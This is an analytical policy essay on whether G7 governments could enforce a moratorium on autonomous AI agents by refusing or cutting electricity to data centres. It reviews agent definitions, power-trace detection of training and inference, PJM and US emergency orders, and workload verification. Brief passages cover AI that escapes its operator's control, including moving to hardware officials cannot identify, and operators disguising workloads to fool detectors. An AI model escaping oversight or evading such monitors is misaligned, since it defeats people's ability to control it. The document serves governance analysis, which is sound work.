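# Could a G7 Moratorium on Autonomous AI Be Enforced Through the Electricity Grid?

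## The proposal and the background it needs

Under the proposed moratorium, the governments of the Group of Seven (G7) would agree to a temporary, binding suspension of certain deployments of autonomous AI, meaning AI systems that take sequences of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. The governments would enforce the suspension through the electricity grid by refusing, limiting or cutting power to the data centres that run such systems.

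The question is hypothetical because, as of early December 2026, the G7 has neither adopted nor formally proposed a moratorium on autonomous AI, and it has published no plan to use the grid against AI systems. When its digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026, they discussed sharing information about the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and the option of a high-level group to coordinate policy. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) observed in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the ministers were debating how to manage the technology across borders, not whether to halt its development. In September, the leaders of Canada, Germany and the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a request for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and perhaps a new international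 institution. In November, Canada and France promised common methods of evaluation in their *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). G7 ministers have also discussed energy, but as a problem of supply. In May they agreed to keep working on a resilient and resource-efficient AI sector, according to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026).

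More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. 春夏冬 noted that Communist members of Japan's parliament have asked their government to press other countries for a pause or a ban on developing the most advanced systems. Antipov (2026), in *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр*, reported on a Russian security news site that Britain wants a "red button" for AI that could turn off a whole data centre as a last resort. This second-hand account is weak evidence of British policy.

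The closest study is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper in which Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly under present law. Enforcing a moratorium would be easier than responding to such an emergency in one respect, because governments could pass laws and survey sites beforehand. But the companies affected would have the same time to prepare, and the power would have to stay off for months in seven countries.

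### The Group of Seven

The G7 members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The European Union attends every summit, but Malay Mail (2026) reported that it does not count as one of the seven and never holds the presidency, which rotates each year. The group has no treaty, constitution, permanent offices or permanent staff, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *G7 Group of Seven*. It therefore has no court to hear a complaint against a member and no inspectors to send to a data centre.

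The G7 leaders produce a joint declaration. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* describes G7 decisions as politically influential but not legally binding. Sometimes the leaders produce less than a declaration. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that leaders at the June 2026 summit in Évian discussed AI over lunch with the heads of the main AI companies, and that no binding outcomes emerged.

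So for a G7 moratorium to be binding, each government would need to turn the joint promise into domestic law, and then into instructions that its own utilities had to follow. Only three of the EU's 27 members belong to the G7, and a promise by France, Germany and Italy would not apply to data centres in Ireland or Sweden unless the EU or the host country legislated.

### How an AI agent runs

A trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The largest models have a trillion weights or more. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inference means running the trained model on new input. Specialised chips combine the input with the weights, layer after layer, to produce a small piece of text, then repeat the calculation for the next piece.

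An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. In *G7 France*, an article for the Évian summit, Kenddrick Chan lists the capabilities this provides: breaking a goal into parts, using tools, correcting errors along the way and carrying out many steps. The chips, however, process each step as another inference request, much like a request to a chatbot for a recipe.

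The parts of the loop can be far apart. For example, a bookkeeping firm in Lyon might use an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The loop runs on the firm's server, and for each step it sends a request over the internet to an AI company in California, which owns the weights. That company rents its chips from a cloud provider, a business that sells remote computing. The provider has installed the chips in a building in Ontario owned by a fourth company. Nearly all the electricity is used in that building. If the chips lose power, inference there stops, but the weights survive on disks in the building and in copies elsewhere, and the server in Lyon still has the record of what the agent has done so far. Any other site with the same weights and enough spare chips can answer the next request.

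### Training and deployment

A ban on training prevents developers from creating new models but leaves finished ones running, while a ban on deployment allows any training but forbids certain uses of the resulting models. The two bans also apply to different patterns of computing. Training a large model is a single planned job that occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Inference is a stream of small requests, each of which a modest group of chips can handle.

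This proposal applies to deployment because a model's autonomy depends on how people use it. The same weights can draft one letter for a person to read, or run unattended for a day with access to a company's bank account. Models that can run unattended like this are already in service, so a government worried about unattended action gains little by stopping only the next training run. The drawback is that the suspended uses share chips, buildings and often weights with uses that stay lawful.

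### How power reaches a data centre

Power stations feed a transmission network, which carries electricity over long distances at high voltage. Transformers at substations lower the voltage, and a local utility delivers the power through a meter to the customer. Very large data centres often skip the local stage and connect to the transmission network through their own substation. A grid operator balances supply and demand from second to second. A regulator sets the terms on which utilities serve their customers.

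A site that draws 100 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 80,000 average American homes. Regulators commonly have special procedures for a "large load", a customer whose demand exceeds some threshold, such as 50 megawatts at one site. Before drawing any power, such a customer has to go through interconnection, the approval and construction that connect it to the grid.

This gives governments several ways to intervene. They can have the interconnection refused, which keeps a planned site from opening but does not affect an agent already in service. They can allow it on condition that the site accepts non-firm service, which the utility may interrupt under stated conditions (firm service is supply the customer can count on). They can also order curtailment, a reduction in the power a running site takes, or have the utility disconnect the site.

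Data centres keep batteries and backup generators on their own side of the meter. The batteries carry the load for the short time that the generators need to start, and the generators, usually diesel, run for as long as the fuel lasts. Some sites also have behind-the-meter generation for everyday use, such as gas turbines, whose output need not pass through the public grid.

Authorities already use this equipment. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their backup generators so that residents could use the grid's power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, a US emergency order allowed a power distributor to direct large-load customers to backup supplies (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).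 Both measures were meant to relieve the grid and allowed the computers to keep running. To enforce a moratorium, governments would need an order requiring the computers to stop.

### Why the grid looks like a good place to act

States have trouble controlling software. Someone with a copy of a model's weights and a fast connection can send them abroad in an afternoon, and the person instructing an agent may be anywhere. A hundred-megawatt data center, by contrast, stays in one place and is visible in satellite photographs. It needs land, cooling equipment, transformers and a power line. Its owner must tell the utility how much power the site will need and when, often years ahead, so officials have a record of it before it opens. If the worry is that AI companies will add capacity faster than anyone can supervise, this slow, public approval process is a natural place to supervise them.

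Electricity is also one of the most heavily regulated industries. Utilities already decide who connects and on what terms, and they cut customers off when the system is in danger or a bill goes unpaid. A government that enforced a moratorium through the grid would be adding another reason for disconnection, and it could use the utilities' trained staff and existing switches rather than build an inspectorate from nothing.

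Cutting the power also doesn't depend on the AI company's cooperation. A government that orders a company to stop its agents relies on the company to obey, to report truthfully and to have its own systems under control, whereas a utility can open a circuit breaker itself. This is why power cuts so often come up as a last resort in discussions of AI systems that have escaped control. Colgan and colleagues consider the case for a power cut strongest in a middle range, where the system is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware that officials can identify. That range makes sense because ordinary measures would be enough for a lesser problem, and a far more capable system might have moved to hardware that officials cannot identify.

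### The argument in seven premises

The argument from these attractions to an enforceable moratorium has seven premises. The example of the invoice agent from Lyon shows what each one requires.

1. Officials can define the covered deployments and recognise them. They have to settle whether an agent that chases invoices counts at all, and then establish that it is running in the Ontario building, where the same chips may be helping a student with homework.

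2. Authorities can refuse or cut power quickly and selectively. If the next hall in the building stores a hospital's records, the utility needs a way to disconnect one hall without the other, or the government has to accept the damage.

3. The sites depend on the grid. With gas turbines and a fuel contract, the owner in Ontario could treat a disconnection as an added expense.

4. The work cannot escape by moving or dispersing. The company in California might send the next request to rented chips in a country outside the G7, or divide its requests among sites too small for anyone to notice.

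5. The law allows it. Some official must have the power to make the utility act for a reason unrelated to electricity supply, and the order must survive when the AI company, the cloud provider and the landlord all go to court.

6. The G7 governments act together. If Canada disconnects the building and the United States does nothing, a data centre in Ohio can take over the work.

7. Grid control adds something that other controls lack. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic took two models offline for all its customers to comply with a US order barring foreigners from them, as reported by Kelvin Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. A government that can stop a model by writing to its owner needs some further reason to involve the utility.

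The argument depends on all seven premises, which makes it more demanding than it looks. If each premise had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the probability that all seven were true would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, and the premises are connected. For example, one well-drafted statute could supply both a workable definition and the legal power to act on it.

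Most of the premises are also matters of degree. A site with two days' fuel and no prospect of more can run without the grid for a weekend but not for a month. How far the premises must hold depends on what the moratorium is meant to achieve. If the aim is to stop covered deployments throughout the G7, a single large site with its own power plant is enough to defeat it. A government might settle for making such deployments slower to expand, more expensive and harder to hide. It could achieve that even if premises 3 and 4 failed in a good many cases, as long as evasion remained burdensome. Premise 1 leaves less room for failure, because officials who cannot tell which data centres run covered agents would have to disconnect all the large ones or none.

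## Which AI deployments would be covered, and whether electricity use reveals them

Before an official can order a disconnection, the moratorium needs a rule that separates suspended deployments from permitted ones. Current law has no ready-made definition. The EU's AI Act refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy" (quoted in European Commission guidelines, 2025) but does not separately define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the Act still applies to agents because of what they do, such as calling tools and planning in several steps. In the United States, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes agents as autonomous systems that pursue goals and act "with limited human intervention". A bill that would define agentic AI in California law had passed the state senate 39 to 0 before a committee took it up in June, according to the California Assembly Committee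 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026).

Developers don't agree on what counts as an AI agent either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires that the language model direct its own process and choice of tools. A program that processes a tax form by following a fixed twenty-step script would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. *Mind the Gap* (2026) combines the documentation of six developers into one definition, but that definition still depends on the phrase "minimal human intervention".

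A ban needs a clearer definition of autonomy than courts need to assign liability, because companies have to know beforehand which systems to switch off. Baker McKenzie reports that a California statute stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, so a judge can hold a company responsible without deciding how autonomous its system was.

### Ways to draw the line

The most direct rule would cover deployments according to their degree of autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers a scale from a system with a single automated task to one that performs every task without oversight, but notes that the field has no standard way to measure where a system falls. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, with risk growing as people give up more control.

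A ban needs a cut-off level, which could exempt agents that already act by themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes such agents, which sent email, managed files and ran commands on a computer. The paper puts them at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, because an agent at level 3 must also recognise when a task exceeds its competence and hand control back to a person. A ban that began at level 3 would therefore exempt these agents but suspend more careful ones.

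An inspector would have to judge a system's autonomy from how people have set it up: which actions the software allows, which of them wait for a person's decision, and how long that person takes to decide. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice and shows how developers could give one agent five different levels of autonomy without changing its capability or the request. An inspector who examined only the model could not tell the five levels apart.

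A ban based on capability would avoid that problem. Officials could test a model in a laboratory, without access to customers' records, to see whether it can, for example, complete a day's work unattended. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that capability thresholds still need significant work before governments can use them. The ban would also suspend too much, because many people use a very capable model only to answer questions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assesses what an agent can do separately from the autonomy its organisation allows it.

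Governments could instead ban named models. An inspector would then only have to establish which weights were running. EU law already provides for a similar list, and the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. But a ban would also stop all chat with the listed models, and agents could switch to an unlisted one.

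Scale is the easiest criterion to write into a rule. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to limiting the computing used to train a model. But that limit would classify models by size, and a limit on deployment would have to be based on something else, such as the number of agents running at once. A single agent with access to a bank's payment system would fall below any plausible threshold.

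A ban by sector, for example on autonomous AI in finance or power stations, would let existing supervisors use records they already collect. It would work badly for general-purpose agents, because the same agent may book a flight and move money.

### Five hard cases

This moratorium would use an autonomy rule, so each case depends on whether a person approves the system's actions one by one.

The rule covers a coding agent that asks permission once a day, because the agent may run hundreds of commands between approvals. Its owner might respond by having it submit a list of planned steps every morning. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether approving the list counts as approving each step. Auditors would need a timestamped record of approvals, since someone who accepts 300 actions in a minute has not read them.

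The rule also covers **trading agents**, and unless the drafters are careful, it will cover simple automated trading programs that have nothing to do with recent AI. A sector rule handles trading agents best, because financial supervisors can demand the order records. Electricity use does not show how much money is at stake, because an order for a billion euros takes no more computing than an order for a hundred euros.

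Read literally, the moratorium would ban a shop from using a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Most governments would probably want to exempt small, reversible actions, such as refunds under €50. The shop's payment records would then show whether its agent qualified for the exemption.

In **a team of agents doing AI research**, each agent might perform one short task and pass the result to another agent for approval, so the rule has to require approval by a human and treat the team as one deployment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI similarly assess linked and agentic systems as a whole, so that companies can't escape a rule by splitting a system up. Finding the team is harder, because if it works inside an AI company, there are no customers to ask. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also warns that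 the wider effects of such internal use may take time to appear.

**One model often serves both chat and agents.** An autonomy rule suspends part of the model's traffic and leaves the rest lawful. This is the hardest arrangement for a government to regulate through the grid.

### What a power reading can reveal

An electricity meter records how much energy flows and when, but not what the energy is for. The same model on the same chips processes a request to explain a shop's refund policy and a request to decide on a refund. The second request is part of an autonomous deployment because software running elsewhere, perhaps in another country, will pay the refund without human approval.

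On a busy server, the two requests don't even use separate electricity, because the software groups requests from many customers into a batch and processes them together. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one server generated text for up to about 20 requests at a time. If one of them came from an agent, no identifiable part of the current would belong to it.

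Power readings can still reveal a good deal, especially whether a chip is training a model. In training, the chip performs the same forward calculation as in inference, then works backward to find how the weights should change and updates them. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy on previously unseen models.

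In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip. They used nine readings that the chips report once a second, including power and temperature.

Disguising the workloads lowers these figures. The accuracy Rahman and Tajdari reported fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the most difficult disguised workloads. When Gargiulo and Kulp mixed small training updates into a stream of inference, their detector caught the training 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the update itself brought the rate back to at least 98 per cent.

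Both pairs of researchers measured power at the chip, but a utility measures it at the edge of the site. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training and inference need comparable amounts of power, but at the hourly scale that grid planners use, training is a large, steady load while inference varies with demand. A faster meter would also show the site's power rising and falling about once a second during a big training run, as thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results.

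Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of the cases without one. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so a billing meter that logs a total every half hour would not work. They also caution that some lawful inference, such as evaluating a model in bulk, may have a similar rhythm.

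This success is of limited use here, because the moratorium requires officials to tell one kind of inference from another.

*Energon* (2025) compares the power trace of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with that of an older type of neural network. But even a trace that identified the exact model would not show which users had connected it to a bank account.

Electricity use only partly reveals how heavily a server is loaded. Luo and colleagues found that the two main chips in their server drew 662 watts at one request per second, 792 watts at four and 802 watts at sixteen. Between two and four requests per second, the server's output nearly doubled while the chips' power rose by less than 5 per cent. A busy server could therefore lose half its traffic with little effect on the power reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), who examined hidden work in *Can Power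 Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, concluded that power alone sets only a loose limit on how much computing a machine has done, because different workloads can produce the same power trace.

The best evidence on autonomy also comes from Luo and colleagues, who ran a coding agent on 50 software tasks, one after another. The chips drew about 800 watts while the model generated text and about 150 watts while the agent waited for a tool to finish. Someone monitoring that server's power draw could guess that an agent was using it.

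The pattern would probably not be visible in a commercial data centre. This agent had the server to itself, whereas a cloud provider would fill the pauses with other customers' requests. Average power also barely differed, with the whole server drawing 1,406 watts with the agent and 1,375 watts with heavy chat traffic. The moratorium depends on distinguishing supervised from unsupervised use, but a pause while a test runs looks the same as a pause while a person decides whether to click "approve". None of these researchers tried to sort inference into those two categories, so there is no accuracy figure for it.

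### What cutting a shared site would stop

Suppose a utility disconnects a data centre that draws 100 megawatts. Some of that power goes to cooling and to losses in the electrical equipment. If the site draws 1.2 times as much as its computers do, they draw 100 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 megawatts. The ratio of 1.2 is a moderate assumption, as *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing share of a site's load at up to 90 per cent.

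If 3 per cent of the computing is covered work, that work uses 2.5 megawatts and permitted work uses 80.8 megawatts. Disconnecting the site therefore stops about 32 units of permitted computing for each covered unit. For a covered share *s*, the ratio is (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. The size of the site and its cooling needs do not affect the ratio.

| Covered share of computing | Covered work (MW) | Permitted work (MW) | Permitted units stopped per banned unit |
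|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5 | 80.8 | 32 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 75.0 | 9 |
| 50% | 41.7 | 41.7 | 1 |
| 95% (dedicated site) | 79.2 | 4.2 | 0.05 |

Cutting the power to a site dedicated to agents is fairly precise, since it stops only one unit of permitted work for every 19 units of banned work. Cutting the power to a shared site stops far more permitted work for each unit of banned work.

A partial cut doesn't solve the problem, because the operator decides which computers to turn off. If running the agents is its most profitable work, it will keep them running and shut down something else. In the 3 per cent case, the covered work and its cooling need only 3 megawatts. The utility would have to cut the site's supply from 100 megawatts to less than 3 before it could be sure of stopping any of the agents.

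The 3 per cent is an assumption, and the true share could be much higher. *KAIROS* (2026) cites measurements in which agent tasks used a hundred to a thousand times as much energy as single chatbot answers. At a hundred times, a site where agents handled one task in every hundred would spend about half its computing on them, and the ratio would fall to about one. As agents spread, they would account for more of the computing that a power cut stops, but the total damage wouldn't shrink. A government would also still need to know which row of the table a site belonged in, and it couldn't learn that from the meter.

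### Could operators declare and separate the work?

Governments could require operators to declare their covered work and keep it in a separate hall with its own power supply, rather than trying to infer it from the meter. The utility could then disconnect the agents without cutting power to the rest of the building. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec already treats one kind of computing differently, with a special tariff for blockchain.

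Operators would have a reason to cooperate if the penalty for hiding agents among permitted work were a power cut to the whole site. If every megawatt of computing earns one unit a month and an operator who is caught loses a month's supply, hiding 2.5 megawatts of agents gains 2.5 units a month and risks the 83 units that the whole site earns. Hiding them would then be unprofitable once the monthly chance of detection exceeded 3 per cent. That threshold would be higher if agents earned more per megawatt than chat, but inspectors could still deter violations while missing most of them.

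This argument makes premise 1 much more plausible than the power studies do. But the threat works only if a government would carry it out, and most of the damage would fall on customers who had done nothing wrong. Separation would also use more energy. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, energy use per unit of text fell by a factor of 3.2 as the server's load rose from one request per second to sixteen, so two half-empty halls would run less efficiently than one full one.

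The declarations would also need checking, and power readings can help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one chip during declared work, which was idling and inference with one small model. Software then flagged any departure from that record, so an inspector needs no examples of cheating to set it up. It detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with the inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

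An alarm in this system means only that the work was undeclared. Someone also has to witness the original recordings, because an operator who secretly trains a model during them can blind the detector. A more basic problem for the moratorium is that an operator can declare inference for a chatbot and then let agents use the same model, and the chip will go on doing the kind of work in the recording. Kimpson did not test this, but an alarm seems unlikely.

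Other verification proposals have a similar limit. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), inspectors keep a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a site, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The paper leaves open whether that work complies with the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests small clusters of chips with outside connections fast enough for inference but too slow for training, although these clusters could serve agents as easily as chatbots.

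To check for autonomy, auditors would have to trace requests beyond the data centre. The AI company's logs would help, since an account that sends requests day and night, each a fraction of a second after the last answer, is probably operated by software. But a customer can slow the requests down, or build an agent on an ordinary chat service by writing software that treats each answer as an instruction and carries it out.

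An auditor would therefore need the customer's own records to tell whether a deployment is covered. For the firm in Lyon, the auditor would check which actions its invoice software can take, who approved each one and when, and whether the records match the emails and payments that went out. Few laws require anyone to keep such records. A US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require covered agents to work under documented, limited and revocable permission from the user and to keep a record of their actions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

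With records like these, officials could identify covered agents reliably enough for premise 1 to hold. They would also know which customer accounts the agents used, and closing those accounts would do far less damage than disconnecting the building. Officials would use the threat of disconnection mainly against operators that refused the audit.

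## Refusing grid connections and cutting power to running data centres

Premise 2 requires authorities to be able to refuse or cut power quickly and selectively. Of the grid measures, only a cut can stop an agent already in service. Refusing a connection affects only future sites. A condition on the supply has an effect only when the utility invokes it, and it then works as a cut that the customer accepted in advance.

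### Refusing new connections

Governments have more experience refusing new data centres than cutting power to running ones. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and since 2022 it has let operators compete for a limited amount of new capacity, partly on energy efficiency. In Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, the grid operator in effect closed the Dublin area to new ones for several years. In December 2025 the Irish regulator replaced that policy with conditions. A new data centre must provide generators or batteries to match its demand, on site or nearby, and new renewable projects in Ireland must cover at least 80 per cent of its annual use.

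Those conditions protect the Irish grid, but they would make it harder for a government to switch a data centre off later, because a site with enough generation to match its own demand is well prepared for disconnection.

In the United States, Maine's legislature voted to pause data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed the bill. New York's one-year pause of 2026 applies only to new sites. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, is closest in purpose to this proposal. It would stop construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed AI safeguards, including safety measures. Congress has not passed the bill.

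Grid operators may not be free to refuse customers. PJM Interconnection, the largest American operator, runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its independent market monitor asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator, to rule that PJM could turn away large loads it couldn't serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026, RTO Insider reported. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club agreed that the growth of large loads threatened reliability, but opposed the complaint as too vague and an intrusion on the states. If a grid operator can't get a clear ruling that it may refuse customers for lack of electricity, it would need explicit new legislation to refuse them because of the software they run.

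If data-centre capacity would otherwise grow by 30 per cent a year, a one-year pause on connections would leave a country with 100 ÷ 130, or about 77 per cent, of the capacity it would have had. This would limit expansion, but the 23 per cent shortfall overstates the effect on agents, because owners can run more of them on existing connections. An owner can replace old chips with new ones in the same building. If the new chips do twice as much work per watt, a 100-megawatt site can double its inference without drawing more power. The owner can also switch chips from training to inference.

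### Attaching conditions to the supply

Hydro-Québec's blockchain tariff is the nearest precedent for conditional service, because its terms depend on what the customer's computers do. It covers customers with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment for blockchain computing, which mostly means cryptocurrency mining. When the utility gives notice, they must reduce their demand by up to 95 per cent, for as many as 300 hours a year. Hydro-Québec needs these reductions mainly in winter, when homes use the most electricity for heating. A customer who mines without authorisation pays much more for power.

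The utility can thus interrupt customers' power because of what they use their computers for, and it penalises customers who hide that use. But 300 hours is only 3.4 per cent of a year, so a customer who runs around the clock loses at most 0.95 × 3.4, or about 3.3 per cent, of its annual electricity. A moratorium would have to withhold all the power for covered work for months. Mining is also easier to recognise than autonomous AI, because an inspector can identify most Bitcoin miners by their chips, which can do nothing else.

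American regulators are developing non-firm service for large customers for reasons unrelated to AI policy. In December 2025, FERC found PJM's terms for customers sited beside power stations inadequate and told it to offer new kinds of transmission service, some of them non-firm. The National Law Review describes these as options for customers willing to limit what they draw from the grid. FERC (2026) issued an order on the details in June. In a separate order that month, FERC (2026) suggested 50 megawatts as the threshold for a large load and described a conditional service for such customers in the Southwest Power Pool, another regional grid.

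Texas has gone further towards a physical off switch. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires sites of 75 megawatts or more that connect after that year to first install equipment that lets the utility curtail them when the grid operator is cutting off firm customers. In a less severe emergency, the operator can make large customers with backup generators either run them or reduce demand, once it has used nearly all its other resources. The same equipment could be used to enforce an AI moratorium, but the law lets officials use it only when electricity is short.

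The Texas law also shows a timing problem. Conditions usually apply only to new customers, because existing ones have contracts for firm service and built their sites on that basis. If capacity grows by 30 per cent a year, sites connected during the next three years would make up about 55 per cent of the total by the end of that period (1 − 1/1.3³). A condition adopted now could therefore matter by 2029, while one adopted on the first day of a moratorium would affect almost nothing. Operators could also keep their covered agents in the older sites and use the interruptible ones for work that remained lawful.

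### From the order to the breaker

To cut off a running site in PJM's region, an official would first send an order to PJM, which has the highest operating authority in its area under the rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the body that sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. PJM doesn't own the lines, so it would pass the instruction to the transmission owner or the local distribution company, normally as a number of megawatts to remove. That company's control room operators would decide which circuits to open and signal the circuit breakers, which interrupt the current in a fraction of a second.

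When a utility has to cut power to ordinary customers, it opens circuits that serve whole neighbourhoods and usually rotates the outage among them. A big data centre with its own substation is easier to isolate because no other customers share its line. Large sites often have more than one line in case one fails, so grid operators need to know about all of them. If they leave one connected, the site can keep running.

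A utility can choose what to disconnect only up to the point where its equipment meets the customer's. Inside a data centre, the owner controls the switches that divide power among the halls, so the utility could cut off a single hall without the others only if that hall had its own supply line, with a breaker that the utility controlled.

A utility can disconnect a data centre in seconds without stopping any AI system in it, because the site's batteries and generators take over when grid power is cut.

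### The emergency orders of 2026

The US government used this effect deliberately in May 2026. A heatwave was about to reach the eastern states while many power stations were shut for maintenance. In its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), the grid operator PJM forecast demand of about 135,000 megawatts with 40,400 megawatts of generation out of service, and expected reserves of less than 5,800 megawatts on 18 May. It asked the Department of Energy (DOE) to let it move data centres onto their own generators, and to state expressly that utilities could disconnect the data centres from the grid to trigger the switch automatically.

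PJM applied for DOE's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) on a Sunday and received it the next day. The order was valid for three days and authorised PJM to have backup generators at data centres and other large sites run "as a last resort" before or during a level 3 energy emergency. Level 3 is the highest of NERC's three alert levels and means the operator is cutting off firm customers or about to do so. Before requesting a level 3 alert, an operator has to bring every available power station online and call on customers who have already agreed to reduce demand.

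In the operative paragraphs of the order, DOE directed the generators to operate and allowed PJM to call on utilities "as needed" to carry this out. DOE did not repeat PJM's wording about disconnection in those paragraphs. Within a day of using the power, PJM had to report which generators it had called on.

Zhang (2026), in *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*, described the order as permission to curtail data centres. This is accurate in that the sites would have drawn less power from the grid, but the order provided for their computers to keep running on diesel or batteries. Utility Dive reported that the order would affect only large consumers with backup generation. It therefore excluded data centres without generators, which are the easiest to stop by cutting the power.

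The speed of the May order is still encouraging for premise 2. A government department, a grid operator and the utilities in 13 states had an arrangement in place overnight, and DOE authorised the measure again on 14 July. However, they had practised in January. The energy secretary wrote to grid operators about backup generators that month, and DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page records an order with the same last-resort trigger for the end of the month. The parties also wanted the same result, since a data centre that runs its generators for an afternoon loses little and helps to prevent a blackout. An AI company facing months without its most profitable product would have strong reason to contest each step.

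### PJM's registry and curtailment plan

PJM also proposed a permanent system under which data centres without new power supplies of their own would have been among the first customers curtailed. Its last two auctions for future generating capacity had failed to secure enough. The latest fell 6,831 megawatts short, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* (2026). The American Public Power Association attributes the shortfall to data centres, citing PJM's forecast that they will account for 30 of the 32 gigawatts of demand growth between 2024 and 2030.

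PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* defined a large load as a customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, counting all its supply points within a one-mile radius, so an owner couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing a campus among several meters. Demand that came into service after 1 June 2027 would count as new. If a 30-megawatt site grew to 60 megawatts after that date, the rules would apply only to the added 30 megawatts.

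Owners of new large loads would receive what PJM called Interim Resource Adequacy Service unless they arranged new generating capacity to match their demand. Under this service, they could connect without waiting for new power stations, but would have to reduce their demand or switch to backup when the region ran short of power.

PJM would first calculate how much demand was subject to the service. The maximum was the smaller of the shortage left by the capacity auction and the new large load without its own new capacity. If the shortage were 6,000 megawatts and the new load without its own capacity were 10,000, the service would cover 6,000 megawatts. A zone with 2,000 of the 10,000 would be responsible for a fifth of that, or 1,200 megawatts. If the whole region needed to shed only 1,000 megawatts on a hot afternoon, that zone's share would be 200.

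PJM would send the figure to the zone's transmission owner, which would have ten minutes to complete the reduction. The utility and the state would already have settled which customers took part. PJM would not name customers itself, partly because it acknowledged that the states have authority over retail supply. Operators would use the service when there was too little generation to keep reserves or power flows within safe limits. They would do so after cutting non-firm transmission but before calling on customers who are paid to reduce demand in emergencies. Data centres that complied would also be paid.

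Parts of this design would help enforce a moratorium. Ten minutes is fast, the threshold is clear, and everyone involved would know their duties beforehand. But the system only divides the required cuts in power use among operators, and any cut counts, so an operator could meet its share without stopping any AI agents.

The registry may be more useful to a moratorium than the curtailment. PJM wanted to record each large site's location, supply points, demand, planned growth, and the size and fuel of its backup generation. An official planning a disconnection would need almost exactly this information. Existing sites would have had to register by March 2027, although the curtailment applied only to new demand. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported that PJM's members had preferred a voluntary registry, but the board decided that this would not give enough assurance.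 The proposed entries describe the load but include nothing specific about what a site's computers do, so officials would still need the declarations and audits that premise 1 requires.

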